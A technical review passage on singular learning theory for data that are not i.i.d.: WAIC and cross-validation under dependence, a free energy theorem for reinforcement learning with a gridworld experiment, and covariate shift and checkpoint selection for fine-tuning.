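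These covariances vanish if the model contains the true chain, because the errors are then martingale differences. In a regular, realisable chain, WAIC computed from the factors p(X_t|X_(t−1),w) therefore estimates the average loss per step on a fresh run. The proof of the free energy formula for a Markov chain is not enough to extend this result to singular chains, because it only bounds the noise, and WAIC's correction requires the noise's limiting distribution. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) still assumes i.i.d. samples.

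A modeller must also decide what counts as one sample. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) note in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that WAIC and cross-validation both need data divided into separate pieces, ideally independent given the parameters. With many recorded series, each series can be one piece, but treating a single long series as one piece gives n = 1, which makes the asymptotic theory useless.

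For models with unobserved variables, the choice of piece affects which loss WAIC estimates. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) distinguishes two versions of WAIC for data in clusters, such as pupils in schools. The version that conditions on each cluster's unobserved variables estimates the loss for a new pupil in a known school, while the version that averages over these variables estimates the loss for a new school. Similarly, conditioning on the hidden path in a hidden Markov model measures how well the model would predict a second output from the same hidden state, not how well it would forecast future outputs.

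### Regression with fixed inputs

The forum thread *WAIC and LOO-CV for not identically distributed data?* quotes Watanabe as saying that cross-validation needs i.i.d. data but that information criteria also work in several other cases. He relies on his 2021 paper on WAIC for mixture models, which covers exchangeable or conditionally independent samples. The paper does not extend to general time series, for which he considers the evaluation methods incomplete.

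Watanabe's standard example is regression with inputs x_1, ..., x_n fixed by the experimenter. The outputs are independent, but each has its own distribution because its input is different. According to Watanabe, WAIC estimates the loss on new outputs at the same inputs, but LOO does not. If the inputs are random and the pairs (x_i, y_i) are i.i.d., the two methods agree for large n.

For example, suppose y = ax plus normal noise of variance 1, with a flat prior on a. The leverage of an input is its share of the information about a, h_i = x_i² / Σ_j x_j². The expected excess loss on a new output at x_i is ½ log(1 + h_i). If we leave out y_i and predict it from the others, the expected excess loss is −½ log(1 − h_i), which grows without limit as h_i approaches one.

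In a regression where 99 inputs are 1 or −1 and the last is 30, the last input has leverage 0.90. The expected excess loss on new outputs, summed over all inputs, is 0.37 nats. On average, WAIC estimates it as 0.39 and LOO as 1.21. Almost all of LOO's error comes from the last input. LOO leaves out that observation when predicting it, which makes the slope too uncertain for a good prediction at 30, but in a repeated experiment the model would already have been fitted to an output there.

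Aki Vehtari disagrees with Watanabe's distinction. In *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018), he argues that WAIC and LOO make the same exchangeability assumptions and estimate the same quantity by different computations. He also accepts LOO for predicting new outputs at fixed inputs. The example supports Watanabe at the high-leverage input, but at each of the other 99 inputs the errors of both methods are below a millionth of a nat. Whether Watanabe or Vehtari is right makes little practical difference if no single point has much influence.

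### Leaving out the future

More generally, Vehtari argues that the validity of cross-validation depends on the prediction task. To study whether fewer babies were born on certain days in a past period, one can sensibly leave out single days and predict them from the surrounding days. To evaluate forecasts, one should fit the model to the observations up to some time, predict the next ones, and repeat from a later time. Statisticians call this leave-future-out validation, and Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari published an approximate version for Bayesian time series models in 2020.

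With one-step forecasts and log loss, the chain rule relates leave-future-out validation to the free energy. The total loss is exactly F_n if forecasting starts with the first observation, and F_n − F_s if it starts after the first s observations. If the free energy formula holds with m = 1, the average excess loss over the second half of a run should be about 2λ log 2 / n, or 1.39 λ/n. This is higher than λ/n because each forecast uses fewer than n observations.

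Leave-future-out validation avoids the problem of neighbouring observations but makes less use of the data. Holding out half the sample had a similar drawback in Watanabe's matrix experiment, where the data were independent. The estimated excess loss had a standard deviation of 0.040, compared with 0.024 for LOO. Leave-future-out validation also takes a lot of computation, since an exact calculation requires a new posterior for every forecast. Reweighting parameters sampled from an earlier posterior saves time, but the weights become uneven as more observations arrive, and a new fit is then necessary.

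One-step forecasts do not measure the error on a fresh sequence. In the misspecified chain, their average excess over the second half would be about 0.7/n, far below the 9.5/n for a fresh sequence. For stationary data with short-range dependence, Vehtari suggests leaving out a block around the value to be predicted and using some of the later observations as well as the earlier ones. Leaving out 50 values on either side gives an expected excess of 9.4/n, which is nearly correct. The block has to be longer than the memory of the process, which the modeller may not know.

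### A covariance correction for WAIC

Kadhem (2025), in *Covariance-Corrected WAIC for Bayesian Sequential Data Models*, proposes a correction to WAIC, called CC-WAIC, that needs no refitting. WAIC's penalty V is the sum of the posterior variances of the log-likelihood terms. CC-WAIC adds their covariances, so its penalty is the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. Kadhem claims that CC-WAIC reduces to WAIC for independent data.

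A short calculation contradicts this. In a regular model with d parameters, the total log-likelihood falls off quadratically around its peak, so its posterior variance is about d/2. For independent, realisable data, V is about d, so the covariances must sum to about −d/2 rather than zero. The new penalty is therefore about d/2, half of WAIC's, and it is still about d/2 when the data are dependent. In the misspecified chain, correcting the training loss for a fresh sequence requires a penalty of 19, but CC-WAIC's penalty is ½. The correction depends on covariances between the errors of different observations across repeated data sets, which differ from covariances over the posterior for one data set.

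Kadhem tested CC-WAIC on simulated hidden Markov models with two or three states and normally distributed outputs, using sequences of 100, 250 and 500 steps. The candidate models had between two and five states. With two true states, strong dependence and 100 steps, CC-WAIC chose the correct number of states 75% of the time, compared with 50% for WAIC and 55% for LOO. With 500 steps, CC-WAIC was correct 93% of the time, WAIC 82% and LOO 85%.

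Dependence does not explain this advantage. In the setting with two states and low dependence, every transition probability is ½, so the outputs are independent. CC-WAIC should match WAIC there if Kadhem's claim is right. Yet at 100 steps CC-WAIC chose the correct number of states 85% of the time and WAIC 60%, the same 25-point difference as under strong dependence. The test also measures how often a criterion finds the true number of states, whereas WAIC estimates prediction error, and a model with an unnecessary state may predict almost as well.

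Kadhem also applied the criteria to the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. CC-WAIC selected two states, the usual number for these data, while WAIC and LOO selected five. For two states, CC-WAIC's penalty was 4.2 and WAIC's was 7.6, close to the expected ratio of one half. For five states, the penalties were 62.5 and 19.1, but the sampler's output for that model was equivalent to only about 7.5 independent draws, too few to estimate a variance reliably.

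The reported values do not match the paper's main formula either. For two states, that formula gives 2,091.8 with the data term implied by the WAIC column, but the table lists 2,098.7. A version in the appendix, which uses the average log-likelihood at each step instead of the logarithm of the average likelihood, gives 2,099.4. In regular, realisable models, this version approximately equals WAIC whether or not the data are dependent, so it does not correct for dependence.

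Kadhem proves no results for singular models. The proof sketches rely on the Fisher information matrix and on an approximately normal posterior, and both fail for a hidden Markov model with more states than the true model. Many of the candidates in the simulations have such extra states. The theorem relating CC-WAIC to a block version of leave-future-out validation also cannot hold as printed, because it equates a sum of n log probabilities, which in general grows in proportion to n, with a quantity from which the main part of the loss has cancelled.

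## Reinforcement learning, where the learner's behaviour changes the data

A reinforcement learner's actions partly determine what it observes, so its data change as its behaviour improves, whereas the data from a Markov chain or a text corpus don't depend on the learner. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this case. It reweights the data so that every sample has the same expected loss, even though each may come from a different distribution.

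### Policies, trajectories and regret

In a Markov decision problem, an agent in some state takes an action, which leads to a new state and possibly a reward. A policy π_w gives the probability of each action for each observation the agent can make. In deep reinforcement learning, w is the list of a neural network's weights. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one episode. Its probability q_w(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and only the action probabilities depend on w.

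The return r(τ) is the sum of the rewards in the episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^(t−1). The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives relatively more weight to early rewards. The regret G(w) is the highest expected return that any policy in the model can reach, minus the expected return of π_w. The regret replaces the excess loss K(w), so λ and m describe the volume of policies with regret below ε.

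Let g(τ) be the best expected return from the starting state of τ, minus r(τ). If the model contains an optimal policy, G(w) is the average of g(τ) over the trajectories that π_w produces. In supervised learning, the loss depends on w and the data distribution is fixed, whereas here g(τ) does not depend on w, and w affects G(w) only through the distribution of trajectories. An unweighted average of g over the trajectories collected so far therefore measures only the policies that collected them.

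Importance weighting solves this problem. If the policy with parameter w_i produced trajectory τ_i, then

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ_i [q_w(τ_i) / q_(w_i)(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

A trajectory that π_w would produce twice as often as the policy that collected it counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio q_w(τ)/q_(w_i)(τ), so one can compute the weights without knowing how the environment works. The expected value of one term is the sum over all τ of q_(w_i)(τ) × [q_w(τ)/q_(w_i)(τ)] × g(τ), which is G(w). This holds for any w_i whose policy gives every relevant trajectory a positive probability.

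So although the samples are not identically distributed, they all have the same expected loss G(w), and only the noise differs between them. The decision problem and the model determine G before the first episode begins, which removes the difficulty that feedback seemed to cause in defining L.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a good action, with reward 1, and a bad action, with reward 0. Its policy takes the bad action with probability a²b², where a and b run from −1 to 1. Then G = a²b², so λ = ½ and m = 2, as in the first example of a singular model. If the policy that collects sample i takes the bad action with probability ε_i, a good action adds nothing to the sum and a bad one adds a²b²/ε_i. So G_n = a²b² S_n, where S_n is 1/n times the sum of 1/ε_i over the samples with a bad action. The mean of S_n is 1 for any choice of the ε_i, but its standard deviation depends on them. With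 10,000 samples, it is 0.01 if every ε_i is ½, and 0.1 if every ε_i is 0.01.

Longer episodes can have much larger weights. If π_w gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the collecting policy gave it 0.5, the weight after 20 steps is 1.8^20, or about 127,000.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Elliott and colleagues define a generalised posterior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβG_n(w)), where φ is the prior and β sets the weight of each trajectory. It is not an ordinary posterior, because −nG_n is not a log-likelihood. To justify the exponential form, they cite a theorem of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, which requires that updating on two samples in turn gives the same result as updating on both together. Every β meets this requirement, although they write that it singles out β = 1. The choice of β matters because the units of reward are arbitrary. With β fixed, counting rewards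 in cents instead of dollars multiplies G_n by 100 and makes the posterior favour low regret after far fewer trajectories.

Their main theorem, Theorem 4.3, gives the asymptotic form of the posterior near a local minimum w₀ of the regret. For a small region U around w₀ and β = 1, the free energy is

F_n(U) = n G_n(w₀) + λ(U) log n + o_P(log n),

where o_P(log n) stands for a remainder that becomes small compared with log n. This is weaker than Watanabe's formula, whose remainder stays bounded. It allows a remainder that grows like √(log n), and it absorbs the multiplicity term. The samples' different distributions do not force this loss of precision. A corollary in the appendix gives the multiplicity term and shows that the remainder converges to a random variable.

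The theorem makes two assumptions that limit the noise. One is that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the model contains an optimal policy. Under this assumption, g and every term of G_n are non-negative. A quantity between 0 and B has a mean square of at most B times its mean, so the relatively finite variance condition holds near the optimal policies, provided the weights are bounded.

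The assumption rules out cases where equally good policies earn different amounts by chance. Suppose two slot machines each pay 2 or 0 with equal probability. Every policy is then optimal, so G is zero everywhere. If the agent has played the machines equally often, the values of nG_n for "always play A" and "always play B" differ by a random amount with standard deviation 2√n, which is 2,000 after a million plays. The posterior strongly favours whichever machine happened to pay more, and the free energy fluctuates by far more than log n, as it did with the two biased coins in the section on Markov chains.

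The other assumption is relatively finite variance at local minima that are not optimal. Elliott and colleagues assume this directly because the difference between the weighted regrets of w and w₀ can be positive or negative there, even in a deterministic environment. They need this case to compare a poor but simple policy with a better but more complicated one.

The proof handles the noise by replacing the central limit theorem for identically distributed samples with Lyapunov's version, which allows independent samples to have different distributions. Lyapunov's condition ensures that no small group of samples dominates the total. For some δ > 0, the sum of the (2 + δ)th absolute moments must be small compared with the total variance raised to the power 1 + δ/2. If the individual variances are bounded below by a positive constant and the higher moments are bounded above, the ratio falls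 like n^(−δ/2). This gives a normal limit at each fixed w. The proof then follows Watanabe's argument to make the convergence uniform over w.

The derivation of these constants in the appendix assumes that the parameters w_i of the policies that collect the data converge to a fixed parameter that is not optimal. This assumption excludes any learner whose policy converges to an optimal one, but the theorem's statement in the main text omits it.

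The two-action example shows that some such condition is necessary, because the formula can fail if the agent stops trying bad actions too quickly. Let ε_i = 1/i², which is, up to a constant, the rate at which gradient descent on a²b² reduces the probability of the bad action when it starts with a = b. The expected number of bad actions over an infinite run is then only 1.64, so nS_n stays bounded and the free energy stops growing instead of following ½ log n. S_n still has mean 1, but only because of rare runs in which a late bad action gets a very large weight. If instead ε_i = 1/√i, the policies also approach an optimum, but S_n converges to 1 and the formula holds with its original λ and m.

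The appendix treats supervised learning in the same framework, but the theorem does not cover data sets whose distribution changes. In the supervised example, all samples come from one fixed distribution, and the general proof begins with a lemma that every sample has expected loss G(w). A curriculum or a changing data mixture alters the expected loss, so the theorem does not apply unless each sample is reweighted to a fixed target distribution.

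### When each policy depends on earlier trajectories

The theorem assumes that the sequence of policies used to collect the data is fixed in advance, which makes the trajectories independent. In real training, the learner computes the weights w_i from earlier trajectories, so the trajectory τ_i depends on those earlier ones. When Elliott and colleagues compare their theory with training, they take the w_i to be the successive weights of the training run, which their proof does not cover.

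Importance weighting still works in this case. Once the earlier trajectories are known, w_i is known too, and the expected value of the next term is again G(w). The errors are therefore martingale differences, as they were for a Markov chain. In a problem with finitely many trajectories, a short argument then gives the free energy formula. Group equal trajectories together and write

G_n(w) = Σ_τ q_w(τ) g(τ) S_n(τ),

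where S_n(τ) is 1/n times the sum of 1/q_(w_i)(τ) over the episodes in which τ occurred. Suppose that the collecting policies never give a trajectory with non-zero g a probability below some q_min > 0. Martingale differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of each S_n(τ) is at most 1/(n q_min). After enough episodes, all the S_n(τ) in the finite table lie between ½ and 3/2 with probability close to one. If g is never negative, it follows that

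½ G(w) ≤ G_n(w) ≤ (3/2) G(w)

for all w at once. Both bounds give the same λ and m, so F_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. The collecting policies do not have to converge, and the proof does not need a central limit theorem.

Near a local minimum with positive regret, the relatively finite variance condition and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bound the noise in nG_n(w) − nG_n(w₀) by M √(n(G(w) − G(w₀))), where M is bounded in probability. The rest of the proof is the same as for a Markov chain with finitely many states.

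This argument needs a very large n. On a grid with four possible moves, an agent that moves at random follows any particular 20-step path with probability about 10^(−12), so the table settles only after far more than 10^12 episodes. A useful theorem would have to use the similarity between trajectories. With continuous states or actions, there is no finite table. A martingale version is plausible in that case but does not follow from this argument.

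Statisticians have some of the necessary tools. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) bounds importance-weighted sums uniformly over a class of functions when each policy may depend on all earlier data. The bound depends on how fast exploration decreases. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives a similar inequality for a single function, which requires every action to have probability at least π_min. The exponent of that bound contains π_min raised to a power that grows with the number of decisions, so the bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proves further uniform martingale bounds and uses them to get faster learning rates. A free energy theorem would also need the noise to shrink with G(w) near the optimum, as it does in the finite case.

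### A mouse looking for cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on a simple navigation task. A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy a 13 × 13 grid whose border is wall, which leaves 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. The cheese starts in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α, where α is a mixing parameter, and in a random cell otherwise. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the regret of any policy can be calculated exactly.

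They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. Each gradient step used 9,600 copies of the environment running in parallel. They tried 12 combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99), with 14 or 15 random seeds for each.

Training often stayed at one of a few recognisable policies for long periods. In phase 1, the mouse ignores the position of the cheese and moves up or left with equal probability. In phase 2b, it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese on the way if it can. In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever the cheese is. Some runs skipped phase 2b, including all those with γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or more.

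They estimated the LLC from 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, values they chose because two transitions were most common there. The LLC estimates in the table are averages over checkpoints within each phase, with standard deviations. The regrets were calculated directly for the ideal form of each policy.

| Phase | Regret | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2b | 0.37 | 126 ± 47 |
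| 3 | 0 | 329 ± 85 |

The regret fell sharply at each transition and the LLC rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. The size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, so the LLC does not simply follow it. The LLC also reflects more than regret on the levels used to estimate it. When the researchers used only levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 are both optimal, the transition between these phases was often still visible in the LLC, although the estimates were much noisier.

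In the second half of phase 3, the LLC gradually declined while the policy stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy. The free energy formula would favour such a change. A companion paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), estimates the LLC separately for each part of the network. In phase 1 it comes mainly from the last two layers, and from phase 2 onwards mainly from the convolutional layers, which process the image.

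The decline may simply reflect growth in the weights. As they grow, the network's chosen actions may score higher above the alternatives, so random weight changes of a given size alter its behaviour less. The estimate would then fall even if λ in the limit of small regret stayed the same.

### What the experiment tests

The experiment does not test the theorem's treatment of noise from changing policies. The LLC estimator generates new trajectories from the sampler's current policy at every step, so it does not reweight trajectories from training. With enough new trajectories, it samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβG(w)) times the localising Gaussian, with the exact regret G in place of G_n. The estimates depend on the shape of G around a trained network, whether or not the training data were independent.

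Several of the theorem's conditions also fail for this network. The theorem requires the policy to be an analytic function of the weights, but the network uses rectified linear units and max pooling, which are not analytic. Its final layer gives every action a positive probability, so with bounded weights the regret cannot be exactly zero. The policy of phase 2b is not even a local minimum of the regret among all policies, because a mouse directly to the left of the cheese would do better by moving right with any positive probability, however small. The policy could be a local minimum for the network only if no small change to the weights reduced the regret.

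The size of the estimates is also a problem, as it was for the Pythia models. With nβ = 1,000, an LLC of 329 means the sampled networks have an average regret of about 0.33, nearly as high as that of the phase 2b policy. Regret in this task is at most about 0.86, so the estimate can't exceed about 860, whatever the true coefficient is.

The formula also makes a quantitative prediction about when the posterior moves between two regions. If one has higher regret by δG and the other has a higher coefficient by δλ, and the remainder is negligible, the posterior changes its preference at the critical sample size n* that solves

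n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

In the earlier example of two regions, n* was about 14,000. With the estimates in the table and β = 1, the right-hand side is about 700 for the move from phase 1 to phase 2b, which gives an n* of about 6,100 trajectories. For the move from phase 2b to phase 3, it is about 540, which gives an n* of about 4,600. A single gradient step uses more trajectories than either value of n*. Yet the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail was still in phase 2b after 2,000 gradient steps, or about 19 million trajectories.

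The posterior gives phase 2b more weight than phase 1 only above the first critical size n*, and more weight than phase 3 only below the second. The second is smaller than the first, so phase 2b does not have the most weight at any sample size, and the posterior should jump directly from phase 1 to phase 3. A smaller β would make both critical sizes larger but would not correct their order.

A test by Elliott and colleagues also supports this. To rule out that the LLC is a linear function of regret, they compared how much the LLC rose per unit of regret in the two transitions. Across 23 runs, the rise per unit of regret was larger in the first transition (p = 0.0001). The posterior could favour phase 2b at some point only if the rise per unit of regret were larger in the second.

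The effect of α also conflicts with the formula. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98 increases the regret saved by moving from phase 1 to phase 2b from about 0.12 to 0.14, so the move should come earlier if the coefficients do not change. But in Elliott and colleagues' linear fit to their training runs, it comes later, at about 990 gradient steps instead of 850.

These comparisons use estimated coefficients, and the true ones might be ordered differently. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how the posterior relates to gradient descent, and claim only a qualitative match. The evidence supports that claim, because policies with lower regret have higher LLC estimates in this task, but it does not show that the tradeoff in the free energy formula causes the transitions.

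This affects how far the results explain goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in its training environment. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the posterior can favour a simple policy with the wrong goal, such as the corner-seeking mouse, until n reaches the critical size. If the estimated coefficients are roughly right, the posterior never favours that mouse over both alternatives. Training may instead stay in phase 2b because the gradient there is weak. A mouse that almost never moves right or down rarely reaches cheese in those directions, so it collects few trajectories that would teach it to move that way.

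## Training on one distribution and testing or fine-tuning on another

If the distribution changes only after training, the free energy formula still holds, because F_n depends only on the training samples, the model and the prior. But λ may no longer determine the prediction error, because the expected excess loss is about λ/n only on new samples from the training distribution.

The standard example is covariate shift. A learner predicts an output y from an input x. The inputs follow one distribution, q_0(x), in training and another, q_1(x), in testing, but the conditional distribution q(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital might use a classifier trained on scans of patients much younger than its own, and a given scan would indicate the same diagnosis at any age.

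### How the test inputs affect the error

Suppose the model contains the true rule, and let D(x,w) be the relative entropy between the true and the modelled distribution of y at input x. The excess training loss, K_0(w), is the average of D(x,w) over q_0, and the excess test loss, K_1(w), is its average over q_1. The λ in the free energy formula is the learning coefficient of K_0. As n grows, the posterior concentrates where K_0 is small, and the test error depends on how large K_1 is there.

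In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007) analyse the test error of Bayesian learners for large n and prove an upper bound on it in a very general setting. They find that lower-order terms, which one can ignore when the training and test distributions are the same, are important when the two differ.

The chain rule suggests why. The learner's loss on one test sample is again the difference between the free energies with and without that sample. The bounded term cancels from this difference on average if there is no shift, but after a shift the extra sample can change that term. An increase of 0.06 is negligible next to λ log n but large as a prediction error, and it may not shrink as n grows.

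If M, the largest value of q_1(x)/q_0(x), is finite, the expected test error is at most about Mλ/n. The expected excess loss of the learner's prediction at a given x is a relative entropy, so it is never negative, and its average over q_1 is at most M times its average over q_0, which is about λ/n.

In a follow-up paper, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*, Yamazaki and Watanabe (2008) report that experiments support the theory and that the model's basis function matters a good deal in some cases.

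### Training on red inputs and testing on blue ones

Suppose inputs are either red or blue, and the learner sees only red ones in training and only blue ones in the test. Outputs are normal with variance ½, and their true mean is zero for both colours. The table gives the expected excess loss on a blue input for four models. The priors are uniform, from 0 to 1 for the model with means θ² and θ, and from −1 to 1 for the other three.

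| Mean for red | Mean for blue | λ in training | Test error for large n | Test error at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 10θ | ½ | 50/n | 0.00005 |
| θ² | θ | ¼ | about 0.3/√n | 0.0003 |
| ab | a | ½ (m = 2) | of order 1/(log n)² | 0.004 |
| a | b | ½ | constant | 0.06 |

On another red input, the excess loss at a million samples is at most about 0.0000005 for all four models.

With means θ and 10θ, any error in θ becomes ten times larger for blue inputs, which makes the loss a hundred times larger. This model is regular, and in general the test error of a regular model is ½ tr(I_1 I_0^(−1))/n, where I_0 and I_1 are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs. Without a shift, this is d/(2n).

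When the red data have mean θ² and the other data have mean θ, the red data determine θ² to within about 1/√n, which leaves an uncertainty of about n^(−1/4) in θ. When the means are ab and a, the red data only constrain the product ab to be small, and after a million samples the posterior probability that |a| > 0.1 is still about 30%. When the means are a and b, the red data contain no information about b, so its posterior equals its prior however long training lasts.

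M is infinite in all four examples. Suppose instead that one training input in a thousand is blue. The model with separate means a and b then has λ = 1, and M is 1,000 for a test on blue inputs. With a million samples, the bound Mλ/n is 0.001 and the actual error is about 0.0005. Even this small share of blue inputs makes the error shrink, but only once n is well above a thousand.

### Weighting the training samples

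If the model does not contain the true rule, a shift can leave a constant error even when M is small, because the best parameters for q_0 and q_1 may differ. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) note in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that maximum likelihood is then no longer consistent, but that weighting each sample by r(x) = q_1(x)/q_0(x) restores consistency.

As in reinforcement learning, the importance weights correct the expected value of the average loss, which here becomes the test loss. The weighted terms are i.i.d. if the samples are. If M is finite and the unweighted terms satisfy the relatively finite variance condition under q_1, the weighted terms satisfy it under q_0, because the average of r²f² over q_0 is at most M times the average of f² over q_1. The free energy formula therefore holds for the weighted posterior, with the λ of the test distribution.

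The weights also make the posterior noisier, so statisticians often use r^s with s between 0 and 1. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (Iba and Yano, 2021) extends WAIC to weighted posteriors in order to choose s. The extended criterion multiplies each sample's loss by r and its posterior variance by r^(1+s). For both regular and singular models, with independent samples and known r, the paper proves that the criterion's expected value matches the expected test loss up to terms smaller than 1/n.

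One of their experiments uses a singular model with a single rectified linear unit and four parameters. The 50 training inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the 50 test inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. When s was chosen from 0, ½ and 1 by the new criterion, the average test loss was very close to that of the best choice. Choosing s by WAIC gave a higher loss. The shift is mild, with M only 3.8.

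### Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

The constant error in the last row of the table also occurs in real networks. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian neural networks with networks trained in the usual way. They averaged the Bayesian networks' predictions over posterior samples drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but takes a great deal of computation. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the single parameter with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

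On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 20-layer Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. When the test images were heavily pixelated, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP solution. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers showed a similar gap of almost 20 points. With one choice of prior, the Bayesian network did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or altered brightness, while an ensemble of ten MAP solutions was more than 90% accurate on the same digits.

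Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to weights that the training data do not constrain. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always zero, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior. Noise in a test image makes the edge pixels non-zero, and each sampled network multiplies them by random weights. The MAP solution sets these weights to zero, where a Gaussian prior is highest, so noise in those pixels does not affect its output.

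Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, the combination must be constant within every patch the size of the filter. This explains why noise does more damage than rotations or shifts, which mostly preserve such patterns. To test this on MNIST, they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP solution was hardly affected, but the Bayesian network lost accuracy. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, both were about equally robust.

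A new prior, designed to keep weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary, made the Bayesian networks more robust to most corruptions. But the networks still did worse than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, so unconstrained weights may not be the only cause of their poor performance. The new experiments used small networks because even these took hours on eight processors.

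Weights attached to always-black pixels add nothing to λ, just like transitions from unvisited states in a Markov chain, so a low λ does not protect against a distribution shift. Ordinary training is not automatically safe either. Izmailov and colleagues note that without the penalty on large weights, gradient descent leaves the unused weights at their initial values.

### Free energy as a guide to fine-tuning

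In fine-tuning, the learner gets some data from the new distribution and can adjust directions that pretraining left free. A low λ might be an advantage because more parameters near the pretrained network also perform well. Munn and Wei (2024) use this idea in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* to choose among checkpoints, which are saved versions of a network.

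Let n_1 be the number of samples in the new task. K_0 and K_1 now stand for the average relative entropy between the true rule and the model's predictions, K_0 in pretraining and K_1 in the new task, so they can be positive even at the best parameter. Munn and Wei define the downstream free energy of a checkpoint w* as −log of the integral of φ(w) exp(−n_1 K_1(w)) over a small ball around w*. To leading order this is n_1 K_1(w_1) + λ_1 log n_1, where w_1 is the best parameter in the ball and λ_1 is its local learning coefficient.

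One cannot compute this before knowing the new task, so they bound it using pretraining quantities:

K_1(w_1) + λ_1 (log n_1)/n_1 ≤ M K_0(w*) + Δ + λ_0 (log n_1)/n_1.

M is now the largest ratio of the new joint probability of an input and output to the old one. Δ is the average, over the new task, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new rule's probability to the old rule's, and is zero under covariate shift. The proposition assumes that w* is a local minimum of the expected pretraining loss, that M is finite, and that λ_1 is at most λ_0.

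Under covariate shift, the last assumption follows from the others if the checkpoint predicts perfectly in pretraining. K_1 is then at most M times K_0, so the volume of good parameters shrinks no faster for the new task than for pretraining. λ_0 and λ_1 can differ under covariate shift, although Munn and Wei write in an example that they are equal. For the model with separate means a and b, pretraining on equal numbers of red and blue inputs gives λ_0 = 1, and fine-tuning on red inputs alone gives λ_1 = ½.

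The proposition can fail if the rule changes. Suppose there are no inputs, pretraining outputs are tosses of a fair coin, and a 1 has probability ¾ in the new task. The model gives a 1 the probability 0.4 − θ². The best parameter for both tasks is θ = 0, with λ_0 = λ_1 = ½, so the λ terms cancel. With M = 1.5, K_0 = 0.020 and Δ = 0.131, the right-hand side is 0.161, but K_1 is 0.253. The proof replaces the ratio of probabilities inside an average by its maximum M, which is valid only if the quantity it multiplies is never negative. Under covariate shift the ratio depends only on x, so one can average over y first and get D(x,w), which is never negative. If the rule changes, the ratio also depends on y and multiplies the individual log ratios, some of which are negative.

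Even where the bound is correct, a large shift makes it useless. Suppose an input has 100 independent normal coordinates, each with standard deviation 1 in pretraining and 0.9 in the new task. Each coordinate changes only slightly, but M is about 38,000. If the pretraining loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum, the bound allows a downstream loss of 380 nats. If the standard deviation rises to 1.1 instead, M is infinite.

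M also affects which checkpoint the criterion selects. In the earlier example of two regions, minimising the bound selects the simpler region until n_1 reaches about 14,000 with M = 1, as before, but only until about 1,000 with M = 10. Neither value of M guarantees the right choice, because the checkpoint with the smaller upper bound may have the higher downstream free energy.

### Testing the criterion on image classifiers

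Munn and Wei pretrained an 18-layer network on 64 classes of small images, with 600 images per class, and fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. The new task had 9,600 training images in one version of the test and only five classes with five images each in the other, where they averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum in pretraining and ran every setting with five random seeds, which gave 85 checkpoints for the correlations in the table. To estimate the pretraining free energy, they averaged n L_n over parameters sampled as for an LLC estimate.

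| Measured in pretraining | Correlation with accuracy, 20 new classes | Correlation with accuracy, 5 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Geometric complexity and neural collapse, two measures from earlier work on transfer, are based on the network's learned features. Free energy predicted accuracy better than either, especially with very little data. Experiments with a different network and image collection, mini-ImageNet, gave similar results.

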